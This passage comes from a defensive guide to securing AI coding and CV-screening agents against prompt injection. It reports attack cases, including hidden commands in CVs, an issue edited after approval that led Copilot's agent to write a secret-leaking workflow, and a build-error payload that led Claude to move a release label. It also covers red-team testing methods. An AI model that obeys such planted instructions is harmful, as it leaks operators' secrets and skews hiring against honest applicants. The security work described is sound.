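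This detector isn't designed to find concealed skills. Its results would also look much worse in everyday use. The job site Indeed estimates that at least one CV in 10,000 contains such a command. At that minimum, a million CVs would include 100 with commands, and the detector would find about 98 of them. If it also wrongly flagged three in every 1,777 honest CVs, it would raise nearly 1,700 false alarms, so about 95% of its flags would be wrong. Three errors are too few for a precise rate, and commands may be more common than Indeed's minimum. Even so, an employer can't assume that a flag from an accurate detector is probably right.

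### Keep the CV in a marked block

An applicant can also write a command in plain sight, and the model may read it before any recruiter does. The third step is therefore to separate the applicant's text from the operator's instructions as clearly as the prompt allows. In Barach's defence, also called ResumeShield, the operator's instructions come first and include a rule never to follow instructions from the candidate's block. The CV follows between an opening and a closing marker. The software deletes any copies of the markers from the CV so that an applicant can't close the block early and write outside it. This adds only about 55 tokens to the prompt, so it is practical for every CV.

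Three filters clean the CV before it enters the block. The first keeps only the text that a browser would display, the second removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters, and the third redacts phrases that resemble commands. Barach tested the parts on 72 manipulated CVs, half of which contained commands paraphrased to get past the redaction filter.

| Defence | Attacks that worked, of 72 |
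|---|---|
| None | 72 (100%) |
| Redacted phrases only | 44 (61.1%) |
| Displayed text only | 24 (33.3%) |
| All three filters | 12 (16.7%) |
| Marked block without filters | 0 |
| Marked block with all filters | 0 |

The zeros come from Barach's simulated screener, not a language model. The screener was built to look for commands everywhere except inside the marked block, so a payload there could not succeed. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the block only partly. The table is therefore no evidence that a marked block works better than filters.

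The filter results are more useful. The CVs used nine techniques, with eight CVs for each, and three of those techniques leave the command readable on the page. Those three account for 24 CVs, which matches the number of attacks that survived when the software kept only the displayed text, so the filter apparently removed everything a recruiter couldn't have seen. The 12 attacks that got past all three filters were presumably the paraphrased half of those 24. ResumeShield doesn't handle PDFs, so operators who receive them also need the rendering step.

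### Defences measured on real models

Mu and colleagues tested two other defences on real models. The first adds one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. They took 10,000 general examples, each an instruction with some accompanying text, inserted an unrelated instruction into the text, and trained the model to point out the inserted instruction instead of following it. The examples were not CVs, so the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of document.

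The table shows how often each kind of payload raised a candidate's rating. The last row shows how many candidates with unaltered profiles the model accepted as at least a potential match.

| | No defence | Prompt rule | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Invented experience | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Keywords | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Relaxed requirements | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |
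| Average of the four | 42% | 32% | 27% | 16% |
| Unaltered candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The study reports the same 46.2% acceptance rate elsewhere for Qwen3 8B with thinking turned off, so these figures probably come from that small model. A stronger model might do better.

Both defences also make the model reject more candidates who have done nothing to manipulate it. Mu and colleagues report that false rejections rose by 12.5 percentage points with the prompt rule, 10.4 with fine-tuning and 19.4 with both. These are shares of all candidates, including those the model would have rejected anyway. Of the candidates it would otherwise have accepted, the model rejects about 27% with the prompt rule, 22% with fine-tuning and 42% with both, though some of them may have been poor matches.

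Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten of them use payloads like those in the study. The combined defence would prevent two or three successful attacks and reject an additional 190 or so honest applicants. In that case, an employer would be better off removing hidden text and accepting that a few attacks may succeed.

The prompt rule's effect also depends on the model. It cut the success rate of invented experience from 40% to 1% with GPT-4o mini, but only from 100% to 86% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. Even the drop to 1% may overstate the rule's effect, because the invented experience, like the keywords, came with labels that identified it as hidden.

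Neither study measured how well a marked block around a CV keeps a real model from following commands inside it. The block is still worth using because it is easy to add, but an operator should test it on the model the employer uses. The instruction to ignore commands should be separate from any instruction to reject applicants who cheat, so that the model doesn't reject honest applicants on suspicion.

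### Extract fields and score them against fixed criteria

The fourth step limits what the model can do with the text. Before any scoring, the operator has the model fill in a form with the candidate's employers, job titles, dates and qualifications. For each required skill, the model must also supply a quotation from the CV. Ordinary code then checks that the dates are valid and that every quotation appears in the visible text. The scoring step receives the form and the employer's own copy of the criteria, but not the CV.

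This form has no field for a false notice that the employer has relaxed the requirements. Mu and colleagues found such notices especially hard to stop with a prompt rule. They recommend fixed formats but didn't test them. Praise should also count for less, because the criteria don't include being exceptional. A polished summary should count for less too, which could reduce models' preference for AI-written text.

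The fields can still carry a payload, as the metadata attacks by Mu and colleagues showed. The code should limit the length of each field, use fixed lists of values where possible and keep the name out of the scoring prompt. It can also add up years of experience from the dates, so the model doesn't have to judge the applicant's claimed total. If a criterion needs judgement, such as whether earlier work is relevant, the model can score it separately and cite its evidence.

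Someone must then verify the claims that decide the outcome. Suppose a job has six requirements and the employer interviews anyone who meets at least five. One false claim would rule out a candidate who appears to meet exactly five, but not one who appears to meet all six. The employer can therefore start with candidates at the cut-off and with anything the job legally requires, such as a nursing licence. It should contact the issuing body or former employer using contact details it has found itself, because the applicant may control the web page or telephone number on the CV.

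A form loses whatever doesn't fit its fields, such as an unusual career change that would interest a recruiter. The recruiter should therefore see the original page next to the extracted fields, which also makes the model's mistakes easier to spot.

### Process one applicant at a time

Each run should receive one applicant's text and the job criteria, and nothing from earlier runs. When several CVs share a prompt, as in the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, a rule against cheating adds a risk, because an applicant could write a false note accusing the others of cheating. If the model scores each CV separately, ordinary code can sort the results. The model can then no longer compare candidates directly, so a recruiter may have to break ties.

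The screening model doesn't need access to the applicant database. The harness can fetch one CV, pass its text to the model and write the score to that applicant's record. Without a mailbox, calendar or web search, the model has no way to send anyone's data out. At worst, a payload can then get its author an undeserved score, and another applicant may lose an interview as a result. If the employer wants automatic invitations, a separate program can send a fixed message after a person has decided whom to invite.

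Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) similarly advises employers to give AI only the data and permissions that the task needs, and to log what it reviewed, generated and did. For a screening agent, a useful log would contain the original file, the cleaned text, anything the software removed, the prompt, the model version and the answer, so that an employer can reconstruct a disputed score. The log also holds personal data, so the model should not be able to read it.

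Employers who buy a screening product can't see most of these details. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises asking vendors how they detect injections, including hidden text and content in images, and how they handle the employer's data. Other sensible questions are whether the product ever puts several applicants in one prompt, and what happens to a CV when the check for hidden text fails.

### Invented qualifications in plain sight

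An applicant who invents a job and describes it in ordinary black type can pass every technical check in this procedure. The text is visible, so the extraction step keeps it and the detectors don't flag it. The model then receives it as data in the marked block and counts it as evidence, as it is supposed to. Barach treats such claims as a truthfulness problem that only verification can solve.

Better detection of hidden text may even encourage visible lies, since an applicant who would have hidden three false skills in the CV can list them openly instead. The employer still gains, because a recruiter can question a visible claim. The employer can also confirm a degree or licence with the institution that issued it. Claims such as having led a difficult project or being fluent in a programming language are much harder to check without a reference or a work test. Employers shouldn't let claims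 of this kind decide who gets an interview if they can't check them.

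## Human review of code and hiring decisions

Even with narrow token permissions, sandboxes and cleaned CVs, an attacker can still manipulate an agent's verdict on a pull request or CV, and operators rely on a person to catch this. The reviewer's approval is a meaningful check only if they see the text the agent acted on and some evidence besides the agent's own account, and have enough time and authority to overrule the agent.

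### An issue that changed after the maintainer read it

In May 2025, GitHub released a public preview of Copilot's coding agent, which takes an issue a maintainer assigns it, writes the code and opens a pull request. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* explains how an attacker could give this agent instructions that even a careful maintainer could not see.

The attacker opened an ordinary feature request. The maintainer read it, found nothing wrong and assigned it to Copilot. In the few seconds before Copilot fetched the issue, the attacker edited it to add instructions. Once Copilot had read them, the attacker restored the original text and deleted the edited version from the issue's history. A maintainer who fetched the raw text before assigning the issue would have found only the harmless request.

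In Khan's test, the added instructions got Copilot to write a new workflow that passed the project's secrets to an action the attacker controlled. GitHub had foreseen that Copilot might write a bad workflow, so it required someone with write access to approve every run that Copilot triggered. But this rule didn't cover runs that other people triggered. Copilot had put the workflow on a branch of the project itself, and the attacker could start it by opening a pull request against that branch. The run had the project's secrets and a token with full write access. Nobody had merged anything, so a rule requiring review before merging would not have stopped the attack.

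GitHub blocked that trigger within two days of Khan's report and closed the gap between assignment and reading in July. Khan had also reported a second route, which still worked when he tested it on 2 December 2025. He withheld its details until GitHub could fix it.

GitHub does not count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, and Khan agrees that whoever hands a task to an agent must check its contents. He distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could check, and an operator can blame the reviewer only for missing the first kind.

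An issue can change after a maintainer approves it, so the harness should save the text at approval and give the agent that copy. If the issue has changed since then, the harness should stop the run and require approval again. The maintainer also needs to see the raw text, including any HTML comments. For code, approval should apply to one exact commit, because an outsider can push more changes to the same branch after the review.

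### Rules for merging

A project can enforce most of the following rules in its GitHub settings. The CODEOWNERS file lists who is responsible for which parts of the project, and a branch rule can require their approval.

| Rule | How to enforce it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never approves its own work | Turn off the setting that lets workflows approve pull requests | A second agent that reads the same hostile text |
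| The person who gave the agent the task is not the only approver | Require a second approval | Two people who both rely on the agent's summary |
| Workflows and agent configuration files have a named owner | List them in CODEOWNERS, along with CODEOWNERS itself, and require the owner's approval | An owner who approves without reading |
| An AI review does not count as the required human one | Let the reviewing agent comment but not approve | A person who reads only the AI review |
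| New commits cancel earlier approvals | Turn on the setting that dismisses outdated approvals | Text outside the code, such as the issue |

A configuration file needs a named owner because hostile instructions in it can look reasonable. In GitInject's blinded review, the added CLAUDE.md included a claim that a separate security team reviewed certain modules. A maintainer who doesn't know how the project divides its work might believe this, but the person responsible for the file would know whether such a team exists.

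The human reviewer should read the changes before reading the AI's comments. One interviewee in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, described going to the line an AI comment referred to and forming an independent opinion. This is a good way to catch a false alarm, but it doesn't help against a forged review, because no comment directs the reviewer to the flaw.

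### How often people approve without reading

When a coding agent on a laptop asks permission to run a command, the user is supposed to refuse if the command is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous.

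Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

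Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its model-based reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers had caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both the model and a tester would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Developers may be more careful on their own machines, but 62% of Claude Code users have either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, which suggests otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

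Fatigue is only one reason people approve bad commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, points out that an approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything inside the script. The study links 105 of its 290 reports of problems to the approval step. In 80 of these the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few reports involved both.

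*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of permission prompts, found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The researchers also tested prompts that offered permission within a limited scope. Users granted limited permissions in 46% of cases with the new design and 13% with the usual one, so at least some of the problem lies in the options the prompt offers.

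People may also pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. They probably reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they must have read the plan either way. An operator can use a sandbox so that routine commands don't need approval, and keep human approval for a few consequential steps, such as merging, publishing a release or using a new credential.

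### Review when the amount of code doubles

The same problem affects pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical director had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

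| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without a comment as before.

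He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings offer some reassurance about ordinary mistakes but little evidence about attacks, because nobody reverses a change until someone notices the flaw, and a forged review is meant to keep people from noticing. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and whose own developers were the contributors.

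Open-source maintainers also seem to have more to read. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submits these changes more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

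An AI reviewer does not necessarily save human time. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after their project adopted Copilot's reviewer, with about 14% more comments on each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* also found no support for the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a growing volume, although its interviews suggest that overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt it.

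A project therefore can't assume that its reviewers will read everything carefully. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. In a project that accepts strangers' contributions, a person should always review at least new dependencies and any changes to workflows, agent configuration files, build and installation scripts, and code that handles logins or secrets. If reviewers can't keep up with even these changes, the project should limit how many agent-written pull requests can be open at once.

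### What a recruiter has to see

Law firms give employers much the same advice. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* calls meaningful human review the single most important safeguard, and Ohio Employer Law Blog tells employers not to let AI reject applicants on its own. Making that review meaningful is difficult.

If hidden text lifts three of 300 applicants into the top ten, a recruiter who opens only those ten CVs may well reject those three. But the recruiter never sees the three candidates they displaced, who are now ranked 11 to 13. To correct the ranking, the recruiter must be able to open any application, see the original page next to the text the model received, and move candidates up as well as down.

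### How far people follow the recommendation

Even a recruiter with access to every CV may just agree with the agent. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people who made 1,526 shortlisting decisions. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on which group of the study the participant was in. These four had equally good CVs, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial or ethnic group and one from the other.

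The researchers controlled which candidates the simulated AI recommended. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates.

| AI recommendations that favoured White candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| All | 90% | 85% |
| About three quarters | 75% | 70% |
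| Half | 49% | 54% |
| About a quarter | 25% | 23% |
| None | 9% | 14% |

Participants largely followed the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured. Even those who rated its advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs than when they had no recommendations. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

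The participants were recruited online, and most were not professional recruiters. A more important limit for screening agents is that the four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded the decisions in which a participant chose that person. The experiment therefore shows that people accept an AI's choice between similar candidates, but not how often they would accept a plainly weak candidate whom a payload had moved to the top.

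*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment by Dell'Acqua, tested 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 CVs for a software job and judged candidates on mathematical ability, for which objective scores existed. Some worked without AI, while the others received AI recommendations of varying quality and knew which kind they had. Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with worse AI. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the recommended candidate automatically.

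Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. In it, a correct decision is worth 1, a careful check takes effort worth *C*, and a check always reveals the right answer. After seeing the AI's recommendation, the recruiter believes the candidate is good with probability *P*. Without a check, the recruiter decides correctly with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger, while checking yields 1 − *C*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter reads the CV closely only when the AI's recommendation leaves *P* between 10% and 90%. A better AI gives more confident answers, so fewer candidates fall within that range.

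The model does not include an attacker, but it suggests a problem for CV screening. A successful payload gives a candidate a very high score, which is when the recruiter has the least reason to check. An employer can require someone to read certain CVs whatever their score. Buying a less accurate AI screener would not solve the problem, because it would make more mistakes about everyone.

### Checks that can find a mistake

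The recruiter should first read every shortlisted CV in its original form and record a judgement before seeing the agent's score or summary. This is the best chance to catch someone whom a payload promoted. The recruiter should then read the applications just below the cut-off. In the example with 300 applicants, places 11 to 20 would include all three displaced candidates, provided the rest of the ranking was sound.

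The ranking may also be wrong further down, for example because the parser garbled a two-column CV. To find such mistakes, someone should read a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing their scores. Mixing in a few shortlisted CVs would stop the reader from assuming that every candidate in the sample had been rejected.

The sample size depends on how many wrong rejections the employer is willing to miss. If a share *p* of the rejected candidates deserved an interview, a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 5% and a 95% chance of finding at least one, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the employer needs to read 59 CVs. This takes about an hour at roughly a minute each, the pace that Wilson and colleagues chose to match real screening. If the pool of rejected candidates is small, the sample can be slightly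 smaller.

If the reader finds nobody who deserved an interview, the employer can be fairly confident that the agent wrongly rejected fewer than 5%. If the reader finds even one, someone should look for the cause and check other CVs that might share it. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take 299 CVs, which is more than many openings receive.

A random sample is a poor way to detect hidden text. If three of 290 rejected candidates were displaced, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them only about half the time, so the employer also needs the checks around the cut-off.

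Counting how often recruiters overrule the agent also helps. If they have agreed with it on several hundred candidates in a row, it is more likely that they have stopped reading than that the agent is excellent.

### What to do with a flagged applicant

Employers and applicants describe hidden text differently. Employers see it as deception. In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, a podcast by two employment lawyers, one calls it "trickery and manipulation". The other compares it to a Brazilian case in which a court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to the court's AI in a petition. An employer assumes that a CV is a candidate's own account of their career, so a candidate who hides text in it breaks the employer's trust before the first interview.

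Applicants who hide text in their CVs see it as a response to a filter that nobody will explain to them. Ohio Employer Law Blog retells a Reddit post by a man who hid instructions in his CV after months without success and said he got an interview within a day. The blog doesn't claim that the hidden text got him the interview. Applicants do have reason to distrust the software. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that one vendor's screening tool produced racial disparities and rejected the same people wherever they applied. Xu and colleagues found that models prefer AI-written CVs, which gives applicants another reason to write for the software.

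The applicants' complaint is fair, but it justifies less than they claim. Hidden text in a CV mainly harms other applicants, who face the same filter and didn't cheat. Inventing a qualification is lying whether or not the filter is fair. Listing real skills in hidden text is less serious, and some applicants don't know their CV contains hidden text because the text came with a template.

An automatic rejection can't take these differences into account, and even a good detector is wrong about roughly one flag in seven. The flag should therefore go to a person, together with:

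- the original file and an image of the page with the location of the hidden text marked
- the hidden text itself and the rule that triggered the flag
- the agent's score with and without the hidden text

The wording of hidden text in a CV often shows where it came from. A list of skills from an unrelated profession probably came from a general template, but text that repeats phrases from the employer's own advertisement is unlikely to have. A direct command to the screening software is unlikely to be there by accident, though the applicant may have copied someone else's file.

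If the model scores only the visible text, recruiters need to decide whether a candidate cheated only when that candidate makes the shortlist. They can ask the candidate about the hidden text before deciding. The job advertisement could give applicants fair warning by stating that the employer removes hidden text and may ask about it.

The flag should also apply only to that application. If a vendor shared it with every employer that uses its software, one mistake about a template could lead many employers to reject the same person, much like the repeated rejections that Stanford HAI describes.

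### What the law requires

*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, notes that the EU AI Act classes AI systems for recruiting, filtering and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They will also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell candidates that it helps make decisions about them. Vendors will have to design their systems so that overseers can recognise the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. They will also have to protect the systems against inputs meant to make the model err, which would seem to include a payload in a CV.

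Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data-protection law that has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, decisions that a contract requires and decisions that national law permits. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

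This rule probably still applies when a recruiter signs off on rejections without looking at them, because regulators expect real human involvement. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An employer that buys scores from a vendor and follows them closely could be in the same position.

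In the United States, no general federal law covers automated hiring, but the ordinary laws against discrimination apply to decisions made with AI. Regulators have long treated it as a warning sign when a hiring process selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of another. Under this four-fifths rule, selecting 30% of one group and 20% of another suggests a possible problem, because the ratio is two thirds.

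Some states and cities have gone further. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about AI in hiring decisions, and it bans uses that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but later postponed it, so employers there should check what applies. In California, rules in force since 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years.

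## Testing the deployment and responding to an attack

Published attack rates come from other people's models, prompts and settings. To find out what an attack would do to their own agent, operators have to attack it while the model is running in the same software they use every day.

### Run the real workflow, with decoy credentials

Most security benchmarks for agents simulate the tools. When the model issues a command, the benchmark returns a prepared answer. To measure what this misses, Isbarov and colleagues combined ten attack tasks for software workflows with five models and two kinds of job. They kept the 69 combinations (attack channels) that they could compare live on GitHub and in three simulators. On GitHub, 14 of the 69 succeeded.

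| Simulator | Working attacks found, of 14 | Working attacks missed | False alarms, of 55 | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 (71%) | 8 | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 80% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu found no working attacks, yet they agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did. Most of the attacks failed on GitHub, so a simulator that always predicts failure is right 80% of the time. The number of working attacks each tool finds is therefore a more useful comparison than how often it agrees with the live results.

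The simulators missed attacks that depend on the state of a real runner. In one task, the payload was an instruction to read the token that the checkout leaves on disk. The simulator had no such file, so a model that obeyed got nothing back, and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. On GitHub, the same command returned a working token. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred because it counted thefts that the real sandbox would have blocked.

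The 71% is not a general miss rate, because six of the ten tasks were designed to rely on runner state, which these benchmarks were not built to model. Isbarov and colleagues expect a simulator with realistic runner state to do better.

A live test can also mislead if it runs from the wrong account. Isbarov and colleagues attacked a workflow that repairs failed builds by putting the payload in a test's error message. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and Claude moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. The workflow never started when they tried the attack from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks first. The tester should therefore use an account with no rights in the project.

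GitInject can run an operator's own workflow in disposable repositories, given the workflow file and a short description of it. Each live run takes one to two minutes. An offline mode rebuilds the prompt and sends it straight to the model in under five seconds. This mode is useful for drafting payloads, but it skips the runner, so operators have to confirm its results with a live run.

The disposable repository should copy the real project's triggers, permissions, cache and pinned versions. Each secret should be replaced with a decoy that has a recognisable value and gives no access to anything. The model's API key has to work, so the tester should use a separate key with a low spending limit and revoke it afterwards. If the real project is public, the copy should be too, because GitHub applies some protections only to public repositories.

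A screening agent should likewise be tested by running synthetic CVs through the real pipeline. The tester should upload files as an applicant would, in every format the employer accepts, because the parser determines which hidden text reaches the model. The CVs should go to a test opening so that invented candidates don't push real ones down a ranking. Some should use unusual templates but contain no attack, to measure how often the system flags honest applicants.

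### Judge the result by what changed

The test should measure whether the attack caused harm, such as a leaked key. Checking the model's answer for the payload is unreliable, because a model can repeat a payload without doing harm or leak a key without mentioning the payload.

| Attack | It succeeds if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A decoy secret leaves the job | Search comments, commits, public logs and outgoing traffic for it, including encoded forms |
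| Misuse of permissions | A label, file or release changes against the operator's wishes | Compare the repository before and after |
| Forged review | The review omits a flaw that it reports without the payload | Compare both reviews with a written list of the flaws |
| Manipulated CV | The score, rank or category improves on the same CV without the payload | Compare the two results in ordinary code |

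Ordinary code should check the agent's output where it can, because prompt injection doesn't work on it. Detecting a forged review usually requires a person or a model to read it. If a model reads it, a person should check the model's judgements.

Every attack also needs a control, which is the same run without the payload. In GitInject's blinded review, the control showed that Claude could find the flaw when it wasn't told to ignore such code. If Claude had missed the flaw in both runs, the test would have measured only its skill as a reviewer. A second control can deliver the same payload by another route, such as the pull request description instead of CLAUDE.md, to show the operator which route to close. The test should also include ordinary tasks, because otherwise an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

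For CVs, Barach counts an attack as successful if adding the payload to a clean CV raises its score by more than 10 points out of 100, if the verdict rises to the most favourable class, or if the model obeys the injected command.

Barach's simulated screener always gives the same CV the same score, but a real model may not. Suppose repeated scores for one clean CV have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test counts a payload as working if it raises the score by more than 10. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 points, so a harmless payload would pass that threshold by chance about 4% of the time. In a test of 60 harmless payloads, two or three would appear to work. Before testing payloads, the tester should score the clean CV repeatedly to measure this variation. If the standard deviation is 4 points, averaging five scores for each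 version makes a chance rise of more than 10 points very unlikely.

### Let the tester know the defence

Testing a defence with old payloads shows only whether it stops those payloads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences using methods adapted to each one, including automated search and human guidance. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

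*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that defences that let few fixed payloads through failed against up to 50% of attacks adapted to them. The fixed payloads were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

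The tester should have the workflow file, the prompt and the filter's rules, as an attacker on a public project largely would. After each failure, the tester revises the payload and tries again. GitInject can automate this with a second model that receives the victim's prompt and a list of earlier payloads with their results. Tests should at least include paraphrased payloads. Barach's detector caught all 36 of his standard payloads but only 32 of the 36 he had paraphrased to evade it, and the four it missed were all visible on the page.

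These tests can also show which defences work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations by an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter may not stop every theft, since Guan's attack on Copilot got encoded credentials past GitHub's scanner.

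### How many runs are enough

The calculation for sampling rejected CVs also applies to test runs. If an attack never succeeds in *n* runs, the test rules out any success rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, assuming the highest success rate the test does not rule out.

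| Runs without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | almost 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Isbarov and colleagues use a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, to get their upper bound of 43% on the attack success rate after five failed attacks. By that method, an operator would need 73 clean runs to bring the bound below 5% and 381 to bring it below 1%. By either method, five clean runs are very weak evidence of security. About 300 live runs are feasible, taking 5 to 10 hours in sequence, but even if all of them were clean, an attacker could still be likely to succeed within 100 attempts. Testing alone therefore can't justify giving an agent a valuable secret that its task doesn't require.

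The calculation also assumes independent runs. In GitInject's tests on GitHub, every repetition of an attack gave the same result, so 300 repetitions of one payload might reveal little more than the first. Running 60 different payloads five times each would be a better use of the time, though ten paraphrases of one idea are closer to one attack than to ten. Even varied payloads are not a random sample of what attackers will write.

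Repetition matters more where results vary. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in tests by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success for every attack, two attempts would have been enough to reach 82% (1 − 0.43²), so some attacks must have kept failing while others succeeded much more often when repeated. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, therefore advises testers to look at results for each task as well as the average. If an agent leaks its key in one scenario out of twenty, its operator has a serious problem even though the average success rate is only 5%.

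One successful theft is enough reason for the operator to remove the credential, without first measuring whether the attack works 10% or 60% of the time.

### When to test again

Test results go out of date and may then overstate or understate the risk. A vendor may fix the weakness that an attack used, or add a new kind of configuration file that nobody has tested.

| Change | What to test again |
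|---|---|
| A new model, or less reasoning on the same one | All attacks and ordinary tasks |
| A new version of the harness or action | Configuration files, permission checks and the sandbox |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Thefts and unwanted changes that the tool makes possible |
| A new file type or parser | Every way of hiding text in that format |
| A new filter or defensive prompt | Payloads written to evade it, and honest files |

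Some of these changes happen without anyone editing the project, for example when a workflow uses a floating version of an action. Testing on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, catches them. Barach also runs his benchmark automatically on every change to his software, and blocks the change unless the defence still cuts attack success by at least 95%. A team testing with a live model could run a small set of attacks on each change and the full set on the schedule. Any payload from a real incident should be added to the full set.

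### Records that must exist beforehand

After an attack, the operator has to work out what the agent read, what it did and which decisions followed. GitHub discards a hosted runner when the job ends, and an attacker can edit an issue, so the operator can't reconstruct this without records.

| Agent | Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The raw text and configuration files as the agent received them | What the attacker wrote, even if it has since changed |
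| Coding | The prompt, model version and harness version | Whether the attack works again in a test |
| Coding | Every tool call, its result and any outbound connection | What the agent opened or changed, and where data could have gone |
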